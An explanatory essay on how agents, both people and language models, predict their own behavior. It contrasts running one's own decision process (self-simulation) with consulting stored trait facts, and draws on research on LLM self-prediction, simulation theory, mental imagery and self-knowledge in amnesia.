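# How agents predict their own behavior: self-simulation and abstract self-models

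## Two ways to predict what you would do

A self-prediction is an agent's statement of what it would do or feel in some situation. An observer can check it against what the agent then does or feels. People make such predictions whenever they accept an invitation or promise to stay calm at a family dinner. Researchers now ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict themselves too. One practical reason is that tests of behavior cover only a small fraction of the settings a model may encounter in use, as Blandfort and Pawar (2026) note in *Strangers to Themselves*, so developers may want to fall back on the model's own account of what it would do.

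An agent can predict what it would do in at least two ways. In self-simulation, it runs the situation through its own decision process and observes the result. It can also use an abstract self-model, a compact store of general facts about its traits, habits and values, such as "I am cautious", and infer what it would do from those facts. The two methods often give the same answer, but they use different information and fail in different cases, so how much to trust a self-prediction depends partly on which method produced it.

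### What a self-prediction has to match

An agent's policy π maps each situation s to the agent's behavior in that situation, π(s). A question about oneself is usually about one property g of that behavior, such as whether it includes an objection or what the second word of a reply is. A self-prediction is correct when it equals g(π(s)).

Most agents do not act the same way every time. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *Me, Myself, and π* by writing π(a|s) for the probability of action a in situation s. The quantity to predict is the average E[g(a)], with a drawn from π(·|s). If g equals 1 when the agent objects and 0 when it stays silent, this average is the probability that the agent objects.

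So far we have considered single-case predictions, which are about one response to one fully specified situation. A tendency prediction is about how often, or how strongly, the agent behaves in some way across many situations, so its target includes a further average over situations s drawn from some range D. For example, "Would you object on Tuesday, if the manager blames Priya for the late delivery?" calls for a single-case prediction, while "Do you stand up for people?" calls for a tendency prediction, and the listener has to guess what D is.

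In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) give an example of the check. They showed Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 a Python exercise about nested parentheses and asked for the probability that its code would call any of a list of built-in functions. The model answered 0.92. It then wrote five solutions, one of which called such a function, so the measured rate was 0.20 and the score was 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)², or about 0.48.

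A raw score of this kind can overstate how well a model predicts its own behavior. If a change to the prompt alters a model's answer in only 5 percent of cases, a model that always predicts "no change" is right 95 percent of the time without distinguishing between cases. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor, which uses only the overall distribution of the model's behavior.

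### The routes as procedures

Self-simulation goes like this:

1. Take up the situation as if it were real. The result is an imagined version of it, ŝ.
2. Run the decision process on ŝ, which gives π(ŝ).
3. Read off the property, g(π(ŝ)).

With an abstract self-model the steps are different:

1. Work out what sort of situation s is, and so which facts about oneself bear on it.
2. Retrieve such a fact, T.
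3. Apply a rule h that turns the fact and the situation into a prediction, h(T, s).

The second procedure never runs the policy π. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) draw the same contrast for language models, between computing the response the model would give and reading a property off it, and retrieving a stored fact about the model. They also point out that self-simulation requires less self-awareness than one might think, because the property comes from the same first-order computation that would have produced the behavior, and the agent never needs to represent its own states.

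You might be asked whether you would object if a manager blamed a colleague unfairly in a meeting. To answer by simulation, you picture the room, the manager's tone, the eight other people at the table and the colleague looking down at her notes, and you let yourself react. Perhaps you wait for someone else to speak, the agenda moves on, and you write the colleague a kind message afterwards. You then check whether you objected aloud in the imagined meeting. You didn't, so you predict that you wouldn't in a real one.

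To use the abstract self-model, you recognize that someone else is being treated unfairly and recall the belief "I stand up for people". You then apply the rule that someone who stands up for people objects when they see unfair blame, and predict that you would object.

A conflict case is a situation in which the routes disagree, as they do here. We can't tell from the example which answer is right. You may have imagined the meeting without the anger you would feel in the real one, so that ŝ differs from s in a way that affects the prediction. Or the fact may hold when you are with friends but not when you are in front of managers. Even if it is true in general, the rule may be too crude for this case.

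### What happens inside a language model

The same procedures are harder to picture in a machine, and a few terms are necessary first.

A *language model* is a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text split into short pieces called tokens and gives a probability for every token that might come next. To write a reply, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a large body of existing text, a stage called pretraining. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) observes that the network cannot influence that text, so pretraining gives it no incentive to model the consequences of its own actions. Later training turns it into an assistant.

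A *forward pass* is one run of the network, from the input text through a stack of layers to the probabilities for the next token. A reply of two hundred tokens takes about two hundred passes.

*Internal activations* are the numbers that a model's layers compute and pass on as the model processes an input. They differ with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed while people use the model. Researchers can read information from the activations by training a simple classifier, called a probe, or alter them by adding a steering vector, a direction that changes what the model says or does.

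*Finetuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples, which adjusts the model's weights. It can give a model a new habit or train it to answer questions about itself.

*Chain of thought* is text that a model writes on the way to its answer. Each token becomes input for later passes, so the model can work on what it has already written, much as a person uses scratch paper.

In this setting, s is the prompt, an action is a reply, and π is the model's mapping from prompts to probabilities of replies. Suppose a prompt lists the numbers 17, 42, 8 and 93 and asks for one more, and the model would usually write 56. A researcher instead asks the model whether its next number would be even if it received that prompt. In self-simulation, the network processes the list much as it would if it had to continue it, its activations come to favor 56, later layers extract the fact that 56 is even,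 and the model outputs "yes". With an abstract self-model, the model instead retrieves information it has stored about itself. It may well have stored nothing on this subject, but if it had stored "I favor odd numbers when I have to seem random", it would output "no".

Can a network simulate itself without writing anything down? Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Self-Execution Benchmark* that language models cannot execute themselves. A universal Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a general computer, can take its own description as input and run it, but a language model has to estimate what it would output. In their example, a user named Annie asks what the model would reply to "Hi, my name is Eliza". The model can fail by misunderstanding the task and asking Annie whether she wants a new name, or by understanding the task but predicting a greeting it would not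 give.

They are right that a network cannot call itself as a subroutine, but self-simulation may not need that. The words about Eliza are in Annie's prompt, and the same weights process them there as when they appear alone. Some of the activations that would shape the reply may therefore already be present when the model has to predict it. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize something similar, that the forward pass that produces a response already represents its properties and finetuning only has to connect a readout to them. In *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, an online discussion of finetuning experiments by Felix Binder and colleagues, one of the researchers names self-simulation as a possible mechanism but concedes that they do not know what happens internally.

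### Cost, detail, input and change

Self-simulation takes roughly as much effort as making the decision, because it uses the same process. That is often manageable for a single case, but predicting a tendency takes many simulations. To say how often you object in meetings, you would have to imagine dozens of meetings and count the ones in which you object. With an abstract self-model, you can answer either kind of question by looking up one fact about yourself, because you did most of the work when you formed that fact.

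Simulation takes extra effort but provides more detail. It produces a whole piece of behavior, from which the agent can read off any property, including ones nobody has kept a fact about, such as whether a number is even or odd. Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict other properties of this sort, such as the second word of a reply. A general fact like "I am cautious" doesn't help predict that word, but it applies to many situations at once, which a single simulation can't do.

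The routes also need different inputs. Self-simulation needs a situation described in enough detail to simulate. If the question is "Would you give in under pressure?", an agent must invent an example before it can simulate its response, and that example may not be typical. Even a verbatim prompt can leave out necessary details. In a task that takes many turns, the opening message doesn't include what other people and tools will do later, so the agent must predict their behavior as well as its own. An abstract self-model needs only enough detail to classify the situation.

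When an agent has recently changed, self-simulation reflects the change even if no one has noticed it, because it runs the agent's current policy. A stored fact stays the same until something revises it. Someone who has spent a year learning to speak up may still think of herself as shy, and so wrongly predict that she will stay quiet in the next meeting. Something similar can happen in models. Blandfort and Pawar finetuned four models on records of their own behavior, and the training changed the behavior that the records described. They report that Llama-3.3-70B, which changed the most, afterwards partly described its old behavior. The lag was only partial, since all four models still predicted themselves better than they had before training.

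An agent that predicts its behavior by running its current policy can be wrong if that policy changes before it acts. For example, a calm person who simulates an argument uses their calm decision process, but may decide differently once they are angry.

### Records and generic models

Two further sources can produce predictions that look as if they came from either route.

An agent can also predict its behavior from a record of what it did before. If you remember the last three meetings in which someone took unfair blame, and you kept quiet in all of them, you can predict that you will keep quiet again without simulating anything or having any view of your character. A model can do the same if its prompt includes a log of its earlier answers. Summarizing the record as "I usually keep quiet" produces something like an abstract self-model, while copying the details of the most similar past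 case produces something like a simulation. An outsider with the same record could do either. Blandfort and Pawar gave a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, the behavioral history of the models they were testing, and it predicted those models' behavior better than the models themselves did from the same history.

The other is a generic model, a set of beliefs about how agents of one's kind behave. These beliefs can pass for self-knowledge when stated in the first person. The Python exercise above seems to be an example. In the reasoning before its answer, Claude Opus 4.7 called `max()` "the idiomatic and most common choice", which is a claim about how people write Python, and then predicted that it would very likely use the function itself. Four of its five solutions did not use it. A generic model can also look like self-simulation, because one can imagine in great detail what a typical person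 would say in that meeting and put "I" in front of it. Blandfort and Pawar found that much of what language models say about their own tendencies seems to be generic in this sense.

A correct self-prediction therefore does not show how the agent made it. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a model might succeed on their benchmark through internal access, cues in the prompt or general knowledge of language models. Researchers therefore ask whether the agent has privileged access, meaning information about itself that it can use and an equally informed outsider cannot. They commonly test this with cross-prediction, in which a second model predicts the first one's behavior and its accuracy serves as the baseline for the first model's self-predictions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the results so far mixed.

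An agent that predicts its own behavior clearly better than an outsider does could be using either route. Self-simulation gives the agent privileged access because the outsider does not have the agent's policy to run. A stored fact can also give privileged access if the agent acquired it in a way the outsider cannot observe.

### What authors mean by "self-simulation"

The literature uses "self-simulation" in several senses, two of which are nearly opposite. Singh and colleagues use it for an internal computation in which the model works out its response without writing it, then reports a property of that response. Naphade and colleagues use it for writing the answer out in a chain of thought. They forbid chain of thought in their tests so that models cannot "self-simulate". Their tests then measure things like whether a model can immediately name a word of its coming reply, which is close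 to what Singh and colleagues would call self-simulation.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) uses "self-simulation" more broadly. He suggests "self-modeling", "self-knowledge" or "self-simulation" for any report of the form "given this scenario, I would respond like that", and would reserve "introspection" for access to internal states. A prediction from stored traits could then count as self-simulation, so the term would no longer distinguish the two routes.

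Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, use "self-simulation" in yet another sense, to mean an agent's written prediction of what it will observe after an action. In one case from a text-based household game, an agent already standing at a garbage can "simulated" going there and described arriving and finding a CD. The game's actual response was "Nothing happens." This was a mistaken prediction about the game and has no bearing on whether the agent can predict its own choices.

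From here on, "self-simulation" in a language model means the silent computation. "Written self-simulation" means that the model first writes out the answer it would give and then judges that answer. Success at written self-simulation doesn't show that the model has silent access to its own coming response, because anyone can read the written answer and apply g. Lindsey draws a similar distinction when he requires that an internal state's influence on a report not pass through the model's own sampled output.

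Written self-simulation also requires the model to produce the answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models had to alter the description of a house just enough to change their own verdict on its price. The researchers told them to imagine meeting the altered description in a new context and to predict their own verdict explicitly. The models did so, with remarks such as that the revised house "would likely be priced below $1,500,000", but the overall results hardly changed. Such remarks could equally come from running the decision process or from general knowledge of house prices, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if a model wrote its answer first and judged it afterwards.

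## How people simulate themselves

Philosophers and psychologists have long debated whether people predict behavior by simulation or from general knowledge. The debate began with predictions about others. In 1986 the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed that people predict one another largely by putting themselves in the other person's place and seeing what they themselves would decide. Alvin Goldman soon became an influential defender of the idea, which philosophers now call simulation theory.

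The theory also covers self-prediction. Simulating a friend gives you a good prediction only if your friend's decision system works like yours, but you don't need that assumption when you simulate yourself, because the same system makes both the prediction and the decision.

### Taking the decision system off-line

Stich and Nichols's *Folk Psychology* (1992) criticizes simulation theory but gives one of the clearest accounts of the mechanism. It starts with a simple picture of ordinary decisions. A person has beliefs, which come from perception and inference, and desires, some of which come from bodily states such as thirst. A decision-making system takes these as input and produces a decision, which it passes to "action controllers" that coordinate the movements to carry it out.

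To simulate herself, a person feeds pretend beliefs and desires into her decision-making system and disconnects its output from the action controllers. The system reaches a decision in its usual way, and she treats the decision as a prediction instead of acting on it.

Stich and Nichols borrow an example from Gordon in which you predict what you would do if you believed there was a burglar in the basement. You give your decision system the pretend belief that there is one. Suppose it decides to lock the bedroom door and call the police. You don't act on the decision, because it never reaches your action controllers, but you now expect that you would call the police. You can make this prediction without knowing why your system prefers calling the police to confronting the burglar. Similarly, an engineer can find out how a model plane behaves by putting it in a wind tunnel, without calculating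 the behavior from aerodynamics.

Stich and Nichols themselves favor the rival view, the theory-theory. On this view, people predict behavior from a body of information about how minds work, much of it unconscious. It might include the generalization that people avoid what frightens them, which you could apply to yourself as easily as to a stranger. Stich and Nichols use "theory" very broadly to mean any stored information about a domain, whether in the form of sentences, rules or connection strengths in a network. A generic model is a theory in this sense, and so is an abstract self-model, since "I am cautious" is stored information about one particular mind.

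The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out to Stich and Nichols that the decision system might itself consult an internal theory of how to decide, in which case anyone who ran it off-line would be using a theory too. Stich and Nichols count that case in favor of simulation, because the theory-theory requires the information behind the prediction to be stored outside the decision system. This distinction also makes sense for self-prediction, because information inside the decision system shapes both the behavior and the prediction, while information stored elsewhere can be wrong about the behavior.

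A simulation might not have to use the same mechanism that makes real decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) describes a case, raised by Heal, in which the mind has two decision mechanisms that follow identical logical principles, one for real beliefs and desires and one for imagined ones. Heal concluded that a definition of simulation should not depend on which mechanism is used. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft prefer to assume a single mechanism, partly because that is simpler and partly because people mix real beliefs into their imagined decisions all the time. The difference could matter for someone predicting herself, because a separate mechanism could fail to change along with the original, and she would go on predicting her old decisions after her real ones had changed.

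Gordon also argued that simulation theory is simpler, since people need a decision system anyway and the theory-theory adds a large stock of generalizations. But to predict behavior with a decision system, people also need some way to disconnect it from action, supply pretend inputs and interpret the result. Stich and Nichols doubt that this is a small addition. They add that the theory-theory can use the same machinery people use to apply their knowledge of physical objects. Simplicity therefore gives little reason to prefer either theory.

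Introspection doesn't settle the matter either. If you ask people how many windows their home has, most report imagining walking through the rooms and counting. Stich and Nichols point out that the number can only come from stored knowledge of the home. So a person may vividly imagine a scene without running any decision process. She may also run one unconsciously and notice only the resulting prediction.

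### Imagined rotation and imagined walking

Response times offer less subjective evidence. If imagining an event means running through it, longer events should take longer to imagine.

Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed each of eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing was of an unfamiliar object made of ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, the two objects had the same shape and differed in orientation by 0 to 180 degrees, in steps of 20. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so that subjects couldn't find the answer by spotting a feature that only one of the objects had. Subjects pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different" as quickly as they could while keeping errors to a minimum, and they were wrong only 3.2 percent of the time.

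For objects of the same shape, response time rose linearly with the angle between them, from about 1 second at 0 degrees to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. Shepard and Metzler put the average speed at roughly 60 degrees per second. Rotation in depth took no longer than rotation in the plane of the picture, although it changes the drawing much more. All the subjects said they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other. Telling them the axis and direction in advance reduced their times by no more than 20 percent, which suggests that they spent most of the time turning the object, not preparing to turn it.

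The result of this experiment is relevant to self-simulation because it suggests that people can reach an answer by going through intermediate states, and that the time this takes depends on how far they have to go. However, the participants did not predict their own behavior.

*The timing of mentally represented actions* (Jean Decety, Marc Jeannerod and Claude Prablanc, 1989) came closer to self-prediction by comparing people's imagined actions with their real ones. Subjects who were good at visual imagery looked at a target 5, 10 or 15 meters away, then either walked to it without seeing it or imagined walking to it. The real and imagined walks took almost exactly the same time.

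In a second experiment, the same subjects carried a 25-kilogram weight on their shoulders. They walked as fast as before, but their imagined walks took about 30 percent longer. Decety and colleagues discuss the results in terms of what the brain specifies when preparing a movement. One possibility is that a loaded walker prepares to use more force. The extra force keeps her at her usual speed in a real walk, but when she only imagines walking, she may mistake the extra effort for extra time.

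Fitts's law provides another comparison. It describes how long people take to move to a target:

T = a + b log₂(2D/W)

D is the distance to the target, W is its width, and a and b are constants fitted to the task. Distant or narrow targets take longer to reach. In *Mentally simulated movements in virtual reality*, Decety and Jeannerod asked 15 people to imagine walking toward gates of various widths, placed at three apparent distances in a virtual environment. The subjects took longer to signal that they had arrived when the gate was narrower, even though they could have imagined an easy passage.

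Jeannerod later argued in *The representing brain* that imagining a movement is close to preparing one. He noted that both involve similar brain structures and bodily responses, and that imagined practice improves real performance. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, visualizing something engages some of the brain areas used for sight, and people's eyes move much as they do when seeing. This is good evidence that imagination reuses perceptual and motor machinery. There is less evidence that it reuses the machinery of belief and decision, and much of it consists of arguments that reuse would be simpler than having separate machinery.

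### Could knowledge produce the same timings?

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thinks we can learn little from most of these experiments about how imagination works. He argues that asking people to imagine an event invites them to act out what they believe would happen if they saw it. Anyone knows that walking 15 meters takes longer than walking 5, so a cooperative subject waits longer before reporting that she has arrived. Her knowledge may be tacit, meaning she uses it without being able to state it.

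In *Mental imagery*, Pylyshyn (2002) illustrates the point with a box that emits long and short pulses. Two short pulses in a row usually come before a single short one, except after a certain longer sequence. Studying the wiring would not explain this pattern, because it comes from English spelling. The pulses are Morse code for English words, in which i usually comes before e except after c. If the box transmitted words with a different spelling pattern, the pulse pattern would change even with the same wiring. Pylyshyn suspects that the regularities in imagery experiments likewise come from what people know about the world they are imagining.

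Pylyshyn's test for fixed mental machinery is cognitive penetrability. If a person's performance changes sensibly when her beliefs or goals change, knowledge must explain at least part of it, because fixed machinery would not respond to them. In an earlier paper, Pylyshyn argued that neither mental rotation nor mental scanning is fixed machinery by this test. Both depend on the instructions and on the exact form of the task. In mental scanning, for instance, people take longer to shift their attention between points that are farther apart in an imagined scene, but this effect disappears when experimenters do not invite them to imagine their attention traveling across the scene.

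The objection seems stronger against the walking experiments than against the rotation experiment. Decety and colleagues asked people to imagine an action whose rough duration they already knew. The result with the weight also fits Pylyshyn's account, since people who believe that a heavy load slows them down would imagine a slower walk even if the belief were false. A vague belief that narrow gates require care would also slow an imagined walk through one, but it would hardly produce the logarithmic relationship in Fitts's law. Shepard and Metzler's subjects had to solve a problem as fast as they could, so they had no reason to wait 4 seconds if they already knew the answer.

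Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) replied to Pylyshyn that tacit knowledge is not a complete explanation of imagery, "if it is an explanation at all", and that the debate needs evidence from the brain. One example comes from patients with left neglect, who ignore the left half of what they see after brain damage. Edoardo Bisiach and Claudio Luzzatti asked two such patients to describe the cathedral square in Milan from memory. When the patients imagined facing the cathedral, they left out buildings on their left. When they imagined the square from the opposite side, they named those buildings and left out the ones they had just described. They evidently knew about the buildings on both sides, but what they could imagine depended on a damaged mechanism.

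Pylyshyn accepts that imagery and vision share some mechanisms, and he mainly argues against the idea that mental images are like pictures. He admits that he doesn't, in his "heart of hearts", believe that imagery works just like other reasoning. His objection leaves room for simulation, but it shows that a match between imagined and real times is weak evidence for it when people already know how long the real event takes.

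### Predictions that go wrong

If predictions can match behavior because of knowledge, those that don't match may be more informative. Stich and Nichols adapted Pylyshyn's test to predictions of behavior. Suppose the human decision system has a quirk that most people don't know about. Someone who runs the system with the right inputs should reproduce the quirk and predict it correctly even without knowing about it, whereas someone who reasons from beliefs about minds will miss it because those beliefs don't include it. Wrong predictions that come from ignorance or false beliefs about psychology would therefore count against simulation.

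It is easy to find cases where people mispredict their own behavior. In one study, shoppers examined a row of identical garments, such as nightgowns or pantyhose, and chose the best. They strongly preferred the ones on the right, but almost all denied that position had influenced them. People who only hear about the setup expect to find the garments alike and pick one at random.

In another study, people in an office agreed to buy one-dollar lottery tickets. The seller handed some buyers a ticket and let others pick their own. On the morning of the lottery, the seller offered to buy the tickets back. Buyers who had been handed a ticket asked for $1.96 on average, while those who had picked their own asked for $8.67. Stich described the situation to several large undergraduate classes, and almost no one predicted the difference.

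In a third example, experimenters convinced people that they were good at telling real suicide notes from fakes, then revealed that the evidence was phony. Most of us expect that we would drop the belief at once, but the subjects tended to keep it.

Defenders of simulation reply that the decision system may have worked correctly on the wrong inputs. In the earlier notation, Stich and Nichols infer from the error that people never computed π(ŝ), while the defenders say that people did compute it, but for an imagined situation ŝ that differed from the real one. The lottery example fits this reply. Stich and Nichols ask readers to imagine first being handed a ticket and then choosing one, and anyone who compares the two cases can see that the tickets are worth the same, whereas each real buyer had only one ticket, either handed to them or chosen. Similarly, people who hear the whole suicide-note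 story know from the start that the evidence is fake, so they never form the belief that the real subjects failed to give up.

This reply could excuse any failure. It is convincing only if better inputs lead to better predictions, which Anton Kühberger and colleagues tested for the garment example in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation* (2006). In a series of experiments, they found that people prefer the rightmost object only in a particular spatial arrangement, and that others predict this preference correctly if they have adequate material for imagining the choice. This removes one of Stich and Nichols's best examples, but it doesn't show that all such errors come from poor inputs.

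Heal defends simulation differently, by restricting it to rational processes. A preference for the rightmost garment isn't rational, so on her view a simulation needn't reproduce it. Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, call this restriction unprincipled. It would also make simulation less useful for self-prediction, because people behave unreasonably on many of the occasions when they most need to predict themselves.

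The critics accept simulation in some cases. The psychologist Paul Harris suggested that you predict whether other English speakers will find a sentence grammatical by reading it and noticing whether it sounds right to you. Nichols, Stich and colleagues find this quite plausible in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*. The sentence is in front of you, so you can't go wrong by imagining it inaccurately. In their 1997 paper, Stich and Nichols say that "actual-situation-simulation" clearly exists, while simulation that starts from pretend inputs, such as an imagined burglar in the basement, remains controversial.

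Children's judgments about knowledge suggest that people may also treat themselves and others differently. In experiments that Stich and Nichols describe, a child and another person saw that a container held only chocolate nuts. An experimenter then told them both that one item from the container had been moved to a bag. Four-year-olds inferred what was in the bag, but most denied that the other person could know unless that person had seen the transfer. If the children had simulated the other person, they would have expected that person to make the same inference. Their mistakes are evidence that they instead used an incomplete rule that people know only what they have seen. According to the experimenters, young children judge their own knowledge by checking whether they have an answer. Evidence that people don't simulate others therefore need not apply to how they predict themselves.

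### Running a model of oneself

In his work on emulators, the philosopher Rick Grush developed a possibility between running the decision system and consulting information about it. An emulator is a model in the brain that has learned how the body responds to commands.

During a real movement, the brain sends a command to the muscles and a copy of it to the emulator. The emulator immediately predicts the feedback from the eyes and limbs, which arrives after a delay. The brain can use the difference between the predicted and actual feedback to improve the emulator. To imagine the movement, the brain holds back the command to the muscles and sends only the copy. The emulator then produces the feedback that the movement would have caused. Grush argues that running the motor system by itself would not be enough to imagine a movement, because it produces only commands, and something has to turn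 those into an expectation of how the movement would look and feel.

People seem to keep track of what their movements will do. *Motor Processes in Mental Rotation* describes experiments in which people memorized the positions of several objects and then walked blindfolded to another spot. From there, they could point to the objects quickly and accurately. They found this easier than giving the positions they had memorized, as though they couldn't help updating the scene as they walked.

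An agent using an emulator runs a learned model of itself step by step and reads off the result, with as much detail as the model can provide. The step-by-step process resembles self-simulation, but it relies on learned information about the agent, as an abstract self-model does. If π̂ is the learned model of the policy π, the agent computes π̂(ŝ), whereas self-simulation computes π(ŝ). Nichols and colleagues call this "information-based simulation" and compare it to a computer model of a forest fire, which predicts the fire's spread from equations for wind, moisture and tree density. They complain that defenders of simulation theory have cited research on such models in support of their view, although that research doesn't show that people take their decision systems off-line.

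Response times don't help much here, because an emulator also takes longer to run through a longer walk. A recent change in the agent would help more, because an emulator, like a stored fact, stays out of date until feedback corrects it. The walkers with the weight might be an example. If they had little practice carrying heavy loads, their emulators could have led them to overestimate how much the weight would slow them down.

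Grush's theory is mainly about movement and perception, so the idea that people also have emulators of their own decisions goes beyond it. But people could plausibly acquire such emulators from experience. Someone who has sat through hundreds of meetings has had plenty of feedback on how she reacts in them, and she could learn from it to run through her likely reactions in detail without engaging the system that makes her decisions.

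### Where the imagined scene comes from

Whichever system a person runs, she needs an imagined situation to run it on. Daniel Schacter, Donna Rose Addis and colleagues have proposed that people imagine future events by taking apart their memories of past ones and recombining the pieces. To imagine next week's meeting, you might take the room from one memory and the manager's raised voice from another. In support, O'Connell, Christakou and Chakrabarti (2015) note in *The role of simulation in intertemporal choices* that remembering the past and imagining the future engage overlapping brain regions.

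Amnesia provides stronger evidence, because it shows what happens to imagination when memories are missing. Demis Hassabis and colleagues studied patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that people need to remember events from their lives, and asked them to imagine new experiences, such as lying on a tropical beach. Most of the patients described disconnected fragments, while healthy people described a coherent setting. O'Connell and colleagues cite this and later work as evidence that hippocampal damage disrupts the ability to imagine future events.

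If people build ŝ from memories, the quality of a self-simulation depends on which memories they use. A person who remembers only her worst meeting will simulate an unusually bad one, and this bias toward unusual memories also contributes to mistakes about future feelings. Adding detail to a simulation can also change what people choose. O'Connell and colleagues describe a study by Jan Peters and Christian Büchel in which participants chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Participants became more willing to wait when the experimenters reminded them of plans they had for around the time of the later reward.

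Amnesic patients discount delayed rewards about as much as other people do, even when they have trouble imagining future events. O'Connell and colleagues suggest that choosing between immediate and delayed rewards requires only a sense of how good the reward would feel, which people can have without imagining the whole event. They link this sense to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and patients with damage there show a stronger preference for immediate rewards.

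The amnesic patients, however, were making choices, not predicting them. Their normal choices show that a person's decision-making can keep working after she has lost much of the ability to imagine situations in which to apply it. Such a person could act much as before but be unable to simulate what she would do at next week's meeting. To predict that, she might have to rely on her general knowledge of herself, which some amnesic patients retain.

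## How people store and use facts about their own traits

If you ask someone whether she is generous, she can usually answer within a few seconds. Psychologists have two main accounts of how she does it. On the computational account, she remembers occasions such as the time she paid for a friend's train ticket and works out an answer by comparing them with what "generous" means. On the abstraction account, she has already drawn a conclusion from such occasions and simply recalls it.

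Psychologists call memory for particular events episodic memory, and memory for general knowledge, including knowledge of oneself, semantic memory. A trait summary is a stored conclusion about oneself, such as "I am generous." According to the abstraction account, people look up these summaries when they judge their own traits, while the computational account holds that they work out the answer from memories of particular events. An abstract self-model would consist largely of trait summaries, so people can have one only if the abstraction account is at least partly right.

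### Searching for traces of remembered episodes

In the late 1980s, Stanley Klein and Judith Loftus began testing the two accounts with a priming method, which relies on people doing a task faster if they have just used the information it requires. Participants see a trait word, such as "kind", and first either judge whether it describes them or, as a control, think of a definition of the word. They then recall a specific incident in which they were kind.

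If people judge their traits by consulting memories of specific episodes, judging whether a trait describes them should activate some of those memories, so they should then recall a relevant incident faster than they would after defining the trait word. If they look up a stored summary instead, judging should give them no such advantage. Klein (2013) stresses in *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* that the test also covers memories that become active without people noticing.

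Klein and Loftus found no advantage. Klein reports the same result from over a dozen studies, except in certain cases where the abstraction account predicts priming.

Critics questioned the control task, defining a trait word, because someone who defines "kind" may well think of an episode such as looking after a neighbor's cat. If so, comparing this task with judging the trait couldn't show whether judging also calls up episodes. Klein, Babey and Sherman (1997), in *The functional independence of trait and behavioral self-knowledge*, therefore had 19 students silently read the word instead. Judging a trait still did not help them recall an incident, and recalling an incident did not help them judge the trait.

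But a method that never detects episodes may be too insensitive, so Klein and colleagues ran a second experiment where it should detect them. They tested 16 students who had been at college for about two months. The researchers assumed this was too short a time for the students to form firm summaries of what they were like there. When the students judged whether a trait described them at college, they were about 0.8 seconds faster if they had first recalled an incident than if they had first read the word. When they judged what they had been like before college, the difference was only 0.14 seconds, which could easily be chance. The method can evidently detect episodes when people use them, although with so few participants it could still miss a small effect.

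A third experiment timed both tasks. The less a trait described the students, the longer they took to recall an incident. But they were slower to judge traits that described them moderately than traits that described them very well or hardly at all. Klein and colleagues argue that there must be two memory systems, because if a single system produced both answers, whatever slowed one task would also slow the other. This conclusion seems too strong. A trait that describes someone moderately may take longer to judge just because it is hard to say yes or no, whichever kind of memory the person consults.

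In *Semantic self-knowledge and episodic self-knowledge*, Sakaki (2007) did find priming, as participants recalled personal episodes faster after thinking about a similar trait than after thinking about an irrelevant one, reading a nonword or thinking about their mother. Klein, Loftus and others replied in *The functional independence of trait self-knowledge* that she had misinterpreted their position and left out much of the research that contradicts hers. They argue that people can use trait summaries without using episodes, which could be true even if thinking about a trait sometimes makes related episodes easier to recall. Still, Sakaki's results make it harder to conclude from priming studies alone that episodes play no part in trait judgments.

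### What patients with amnesia know about themselves

People with normal memory have both sources available. Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides (2002) concede in *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self* that no experiment on such people can rule out either account. Patients who have lost their episodic memory provide a better test, because if the computational account is right, they should no longer know what they are like.

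*Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient* (Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom, 1996) describes one of these patients, W.J., an 18-year-old student who hit her head in a fall. Five days later, she could not recall any events from the previous six months, which included her first term at college. Three women with normal memory recalled an event from that period for 96 percent of the cue words they heard. W.J. then rated how well 80 trait words described her at college, and did so again four weeks later, when her memories had returned. Her two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.78 for two women who had their memories throughout. Her ratings also agreed with her boyfriend's as closely as the control women's did with their partners'. She accepted 19 unflattering traits, including "boring" and "undependable", so her ratings were not simply flattering.

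W.J. could still remember parts of her earlier life, and Rathbone (2009) suggests that she may have used those memories to describe herself. To check for this, Klein and colleagues had also asked her to rate herself as she was in high school. Those ratings correlated at 0.53 with her later ratings of herself at college, while the two sets of college ratings correlated at 0.74. She therefore seems to have known something specific about her college self, but the difference only just passed a one-tailed significance test, and older memories could explain much of the agreement.

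After a motorcycle accident in 1981, K.C., a patient whom Endel Tulving studied, could not recall anything he had ever done. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, the accident also changed his personality from thrill-seeking and extroverted to reserved and rather tranquil. Tulving twice asked him to rate himself on a list of trait words. His two sets of answers agreed 78 percent of the time, and they agreed with his mother's answers about him 73 percent of the time. In *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation*, Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues (2016) note that K.C.'s ratings matched his mother's view of his current personality, not his old one. He can't have been repeating what he knew about himself before the accident, so he must have either learned about his new personality without remembering the behavior that revealed it or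 found some way to work it out.

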